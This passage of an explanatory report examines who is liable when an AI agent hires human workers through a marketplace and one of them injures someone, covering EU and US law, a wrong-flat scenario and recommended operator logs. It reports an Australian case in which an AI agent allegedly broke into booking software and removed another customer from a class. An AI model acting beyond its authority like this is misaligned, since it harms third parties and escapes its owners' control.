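| Developer | Only the developer can retrain the model, and one fix protects everybody | It can't see the address or the worker, or foresee every use of a general model |
| Operator | It chose which tasks the agent may arrange and which checks come first | It may have relied on a model or a worker's profile with faults it couldn't detect |
| User | They set the goal and benefit from the result | Ordinary customers can't supervise software that a company sold them as able to act alone |
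| Marketplace | It controls the accounts and can see both sides of the job | It chose neither the task nor the worker, and vetting every job could make small errands too expensive |
| Worker | They are the only person at the scene and can stop | They see only their own instructions and usually have the least money |

Opinions differ most about the developer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model law that would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Connecting a model to a marketplace would probably not count as such an alteration, since developers advertise that their models can use outside tools. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, according to Axios' *Making companies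 liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). But she would assign some responsibility to companies that host or deploy a model if their choices contribute to the harm.

Making the developer answer first makes sense when the model does something nobody asked for. Axios describes an Australian case in which a man wanted a place in a fully booked fitness class, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer to make room. Holding the developer responsible first makes less sense when an agent sends someone to the wrong home, because the best safeguards, such as confirming the address or asking a human to approve the visit, are in the operator's software.

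The operator should therefore compensate the injured person first, then recover money from the developer or marketplace if it can prove either was at fault. This spares the injured person from sorting out a dispute between three companies. The arrangement fails if the operator cannot pay, so a marketplace should require proof of insurance before it accepts tasks in private homes.

### Negligence and responsibility for the agent's acts

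An injured person can already sue the operator for negligence, but courts have yet to settle what reasonable care means for a dispatching agent. An American judge, Learned Hand, proposed a useful test in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose 2% of an operator's visits go to the wrong address, and a message asking the customer to confirm the address would catch nine in ten of these errors, preventing 18 wrong visits in every 1,000. If one wrong visit in 500 causes an injury, at an average cost of $100,000, then *P* × *L* is 0.018 × 0.002 × $100,000 = $3.60 per visit. An automatic message costs far less than that, so leaving it out would be careless. A $5 phone call by an employee would be too expensive by this test, unless injuries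 were at least 40% more common or more costly.

The operator is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer the chatbot had misinformed about fares. The case involved a small sum and doesn't bind other courts, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that sends a worker the wrong address.

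The word "agent" can be misleading in law. Under the law of agency, a person or company (the principal) can be responsible for what a human agent does with the principal's authority. That law assumes the agent is a legal person, which an AI system is not. A court can more simply hold the operator responsible, much as it would a principal, by treating a message from the software as a message from the operator.

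When a worker carelessly injures someone, the operator's liability may depend on whether the worker is an employee. Employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes at work, but not for those of independent contractors. If an operator picks a suitable contractor and gives correct instructions, but the contractor carelessly drops a wardrobe on a passer-by who has never used the marketplace, the passer-by may have a claim only against the contractor.

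Contracts mostly settle what the parties behind the agent owe one another. A worker can claim an unpaid fee under a contract, and an operator can try to recover damages from the developer. But these contracts, like the app providers' disclaimers, don't bind a resident who never accepted them.

### EU product liability from December 2026

From 9 December 2026, people in the EU will have a clearer way to claim over faulty software without proving that anyone was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive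 2024/2853*. Older products stay under earlier rules, so software's release date may decide which rules apply.

The directive's definition of "manufacturer" includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. An operator that builds a dispatching agent for its business can therefore be liable even if it never sells the agent. The maker of a defective component, such as an AI model, can be liable too. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

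The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several rules make this easier to prove:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes a defect.
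- The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it is enough to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

Defendants can rebut these presumptions. They can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer also has a good defence if the fault lay in how the operator designed the agent around the developer's model. But no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes the injured person, and a worker's carelessness doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.

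The directive won't cover every wrong dispatch. It lets people claim compensation for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for some damage to property and data, but not for a lost fee or a wasted trip. If a user types the wrong flat number and the agent passes it on, the software may not be defective. The directive's rules for online platforms concern sales of products, so they don't make a marketplace responsible for a worker's mistakes.

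Claims based on carelessness still depend on each country's law. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the renewed calls for legislation.

### EU rules on dispatch systems

The EU's AI Act (*AI Act Documents*) classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, or to dispatch emergency first response services or set their priority. An AI system that decides which callers get an ambulance first clearly qualifies. Responder apps are harder to classify, because an app that ranks volunteers by distance under a fixed rule may not count as AI.

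An agent that hires a stranger to check on an elderly man may be high-risk even though it isn't dispatching an emergency service in the usual sense. The list also covers AI that recruits people or allocates work according to their behaviour or personal traits, which could easily include an agent that picks workers by their ratings and past replies.

The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. From then on, organisations that deploy high-risk systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them and must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

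The European Union's amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also affects operators that turn somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one. Such an operator takes over the provider's legal duties. The original provider then has to share technical documentation and known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An operator should check for such a clause before it builds a dispatching agent, since it could otherwise take on all the provider's duties without getting much of the information it needs to meet them.

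### EU rules on automated management

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers digital labour platforms that organise paid work and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A site that only displays listings may fall outside the directive. A company whose agent regularly hires people, instructs them and checks their photos may well be a platform, even if it finds the workers on another site.

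A platform must tell workers which automated systems it uses and what kinds of decisions they make or support. It needs trained staff with the authority to overrule the software, and at least every two years it must review how the software's decisions affect workers. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, so an agent can't do this by itself after a complaint. Workers can also ask for an explanation of automated decisions and for a human review of important ones, such as a refusal to pay.

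These rules protect self-employed workers too. For employees, the platform must also assess safety risks and may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on them. An agent that sends ten messages about a late delivery could breach the rule on pressure.

National law must presume that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Someone who holds a sign in a square once for $70 will probably remain a contractor. A worker who makes daily visits on a route set by an agent, and takes a photo at every door, has a much better case for being an employee. If that worker is an employee, the company will usually be liable for their carelessness as well.

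### American law and the SAFE AI Act

The United States has no federal law that settles who pays when an AI agent injures a third party, so claimants rely mostly on state negligence and product liability law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability (liability without proof of fault) on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system, which is difficult while the industry has few settled standards.

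A claimant may not always need to know how the model works. In Lior's example, a self-driving car runs a red light, and a court could infer fault from that alone. The same argument would apply to an agent that had the right address on file but sent someone to a different one. It would be weaker if several companies had handled the address.

The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). As of early December 2026, it is only a discussion draft, with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so they would not apply until July 2028 even if it became law in January 2027. Its sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline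 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

A liability rule like this would clearly help someone if a worker entered their home because the model had invented an address. It would help much less if a person had typed the wrong address and the model had copied it correctly, because the model would then have done what its user asked.

Other proposals divide responsibility differently:

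- **The CLAIM Act** would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- **The AI LEAD Act** would usually require someone who alleges a defective design to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, according to the bill's text from the U.S. Senate. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the company that deployed the system may have to pay in its place, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains.
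- **The RISE Act**, a 2025 bill, would shield developers that publish detailed documentation and known failures, while doctors and other professionals would stay liable for how they use AI. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that the shield would disappear if the developer acted recklessly.

The AI LEAD Act's stand-in rule is the most useful of these for someone injured by a worker, because the injured person may be able to find the company that sent the worker but not a developer on another continent.

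### When the helper doesn't know the plan

Most serious crimes require intent or knowledge. A worker who rents a van for an AI agent commits no crime if they don't know that the agent's user plans to use it in a bank robbery.

The user can still be guilty under the English doctrine of innocent agency, which treats a person who uses an unwitting helper to commit a crime as if they had committed it themselves. Krook illustrates this with an old case, *Saunders & Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child without knowing it was poisoned. The child died, and the man was guilty of murder. An AI agent between the user and the worker shouldn't change the outcome, since a court can treat the software as the user's tool.

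The worker's protection also has limits. Someone who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may count as knowing about it. An honest mistake is a weaker defence in civil law than in criminal law. In England, a worker who enters the wrong flat has trespassed even if they believed it was the right one. If they collect somebody else's parcel and hand it to a thief, they may owe the owner its value.

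Krook argues that the law leaves a clear "responsibility gap". He considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker would each be liable in five scenarios. Of the 20 results, he finds the party clearly liable in one, not liable in nine, and possibly liable in ten, depending on things like knowledge or negligence.

In all five scenarios, at least one human could be liable if they knew enough. Each of the 20 results covers only one party, and five of the nine results of no liability are for the AI agent itself, which can't be liable in any scenario. The analysis covers only criminal law, whereas someone who sues for negligence or over a defective product doesn't have to prove intent.

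A smaller gap in responsibility remains. In Krook's pyramid scheme example, probably nobody has committed a crime if the workers knew nothing of the scheme and neither the user nor the developer could reasonably have expected it. The victims may also struggle to win compensation. A negligence claim would be much stronger if the operator had ignored warnings or given the agent a large budget without limits. If somebody dies, English law can punish gross carelessness as manslaughter.

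Krook's scenario of an unknown user is mainly a problem of evidence. The user may be plainly guilty, but the police can't charge them without identifying them. Creating new crimes for workers, who may be the only people the police can identify, would punish the wrong person. Marketplaces can help more by verifying who is behind each account.

### The wrong flat, through an ambulance service's app

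Suppose that in spring 2027, in an EU country where negligence law resembles England's, an 82-year-old man collapses in flat 12. The system lists the responder as trained, but he has never learned first aid. His phone shows flat 21, so he goes there. The door is unlocked and a woman is asleep in an armchair. He mistakes her for the patient, pulls her to the floor and starts chest compressions, which break three of her ribs.

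If an ambulance service alerted the responder through an app, the woman can trace the wrong number fairly easily. The call recording contains the number that the caller gave, the dispatch computer has what the call handler typed, and the app's log shows what it sent to the phone:

- If the caller said 12 and the call handler typed 21, the ambulance service will probably have to answer for its employee's mistake.
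- If the call handler typed 12 and the app sent 21, the woman can claim against the app's supplier. Under the new product liability rules she wouldn't have to prove carelessness, provided they cover that software.
- If the caller said 21, she may have no good claim over the address, unless the call handler had a reason to doubt it.

The responder's lack of training matters only if it contributed to her injury. It probably did, since a trained person would have checked whether she responded and was breathing normally. The sign-up file should show why the service listed him as trained. If the service openly accepts people without training, as Denmark's does, accepting him wasn't careless in itself, but recording a qualification he never had may have been.

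The responder is an unpaid volunteer, so a Good Samaritan law or a lenient court will probably protect them. The man in flat 12 may also have a claim because help reached him late, but he would have to prove that the delay made his condition worse.

In this case, tracing the mistake is most likely to fail if the service deletes the recording or never looks for the error. The woman at least knows whom to ask, because the responder can name the service that alerted him.

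### The same mistake, through an AI agent

Now suppose the man's daughter pays a company for a check-in service, and its AI agent phones him every morning. When he doesn't answer, the agent writes a marketplace listing and hires the same untrained man, whose profile mentions first aid. The listing gives flat 21, and no human reviews it before he accepts.

The wrong number could have come from the daughter's sign-up form, the operator's customer database, the AI model or the marketplace's address form. If no logs survive and the four sources are equally likely, each has a 25% chance of having caused the error. In an ordinary negligence case, the woman has to show that a defendant's mistake more likely than not caused her injury. She could therefore lose against all four, even though one of them must have made the error.

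Her best claim is that, wherever the wrong number came from, the operator should have asked the daughter to confirm the address and told the worker to check the resident's name at the door. She can add that the operator accepted an unproven claim of first aid training. To support these arguments she needs the agent's instructions and the operator's rules for approving visits, which are easier to obtain than an explanation of what happened inside the model.

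The claims against the others depend more on the details:

- **The worker** was careless, and as a paid worker he will usually have no Good Samaritan protection. But he may have neither insurance nor savings.
- **The marketplace** is in a weak position if it displayed a first aid badge without checking a certificate. If it only repeated what the worker had written about himself, the claim against it is much harder.
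- **The developer** may be liable if its model changed 12 into 21. It will probably reply that language models sometimes make such errors and that the operator should have designed the agent to catch them.
- **The daughter** is an unlikely defendant unless she gave the wrong number, and even then a court may see it as an ordinary slip that the operator should have expected.

Tracing the person responsible can fail much earlier than in the app version. A requester on RentAHuman can register an agent with only a name and an email address, so the woman may be unable to find the operator without a court order for the marketplace's login and payment records. The worker couldn't help her much, because workers on the site see a description of their task but not its purpose.

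The marketplace's public records also lack the most important details. According to Mehta and Deshkumar, listings on RentAHuman had no field for the model version, the source of the address or the person who approved the task. Each listing contained the description, required skills, location, price, account identifier, times, and counts of views and applications. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 also showed that nobody had filled a place, so the status doesn't prove that anyone went. The site may keep better records internally, but its developer documentation didn't specify how long it retained listings.

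The AI Act wouldn't help the woman either, because its duties to keep logs don't start until December 2027.

### Records an operator should keep

The operator needs to save enough to follow the flat number from the daughter's form to the worker's phone. That takes seven records:

| Record | What to save | What it would settle in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's own words, the overall aim and the verified account holder | Whether the daughter gave flat 12 or 21, and who ordered the visit |
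| Model version | The exact model and agent software, with their settings and release dates | Which product acted and which liability rules apply |
| Data used | A copy of the address and other information as the agent received it | Whether the number was wrong before it reached the model |
| Candidates considered | The people available, the proof of their skills and the reason for the choice | Whether the agent passed over someone with first aid training |
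| Instructions | The exact text sent to the worker, including later changes | Whether the agent told the worker to check the resident's name |
| Approvals | Who approved the visit, when, and what they could see | Whether a human had a fair chance to notice the error |
| Replies | The worker's questions and reports, with the agent's answers | Whether the worker raised a doubt that the agent ignored |

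The operator has to save these during the job. Asking the model later why it wrote "21" produces new text that may be only a plausible guess. Running the same request again may not help, since a language model can give a different answer each time and the developer may have withdrawn the old version.

When the agent sends instructions, the worker and the marketplace should each get a copy, so that the operator can't change the record unnoticed after an accident. An ambulance crew falsified its arrival time in the London asthma case, and a company facing a large claim has a similar reason to alter its logs.

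Keeping logs for six months isn't enough. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue, starting when they know or should know about the damage, the defect and who may be liable. An operator that deletes its logs after six months would have none for at least two and a half of those years. Four years would be a sensible minimum for logs of visits to private homes, and the operator should preserve everything as soon as someone reports an injury. Because the full records contain addresses and health details, the operator should restrict who can read them and delete those of uneventful parcel deliveries much sooner.

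The directive may tempt operators to keep fewer records. A court presumes a defect when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has, but this presumption does not cover logs the company never kept. The injured person could still argue that proof is excessively difficult, but would first have to show that a defect was likely. The AI Act's duty to keep logs should partly close this loophole for high-risk systems. Until that duty applies, marketplaces and insurers could require logs as a condition of doing business.

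An operator can test its records without waiting for an accident. Every few months, someone who didn't build the agent should pick a finished job and try to trace the address from the original request to the worker's phone. If they can't, the operator should fix the gap before the agent sends anyone else to a private home.
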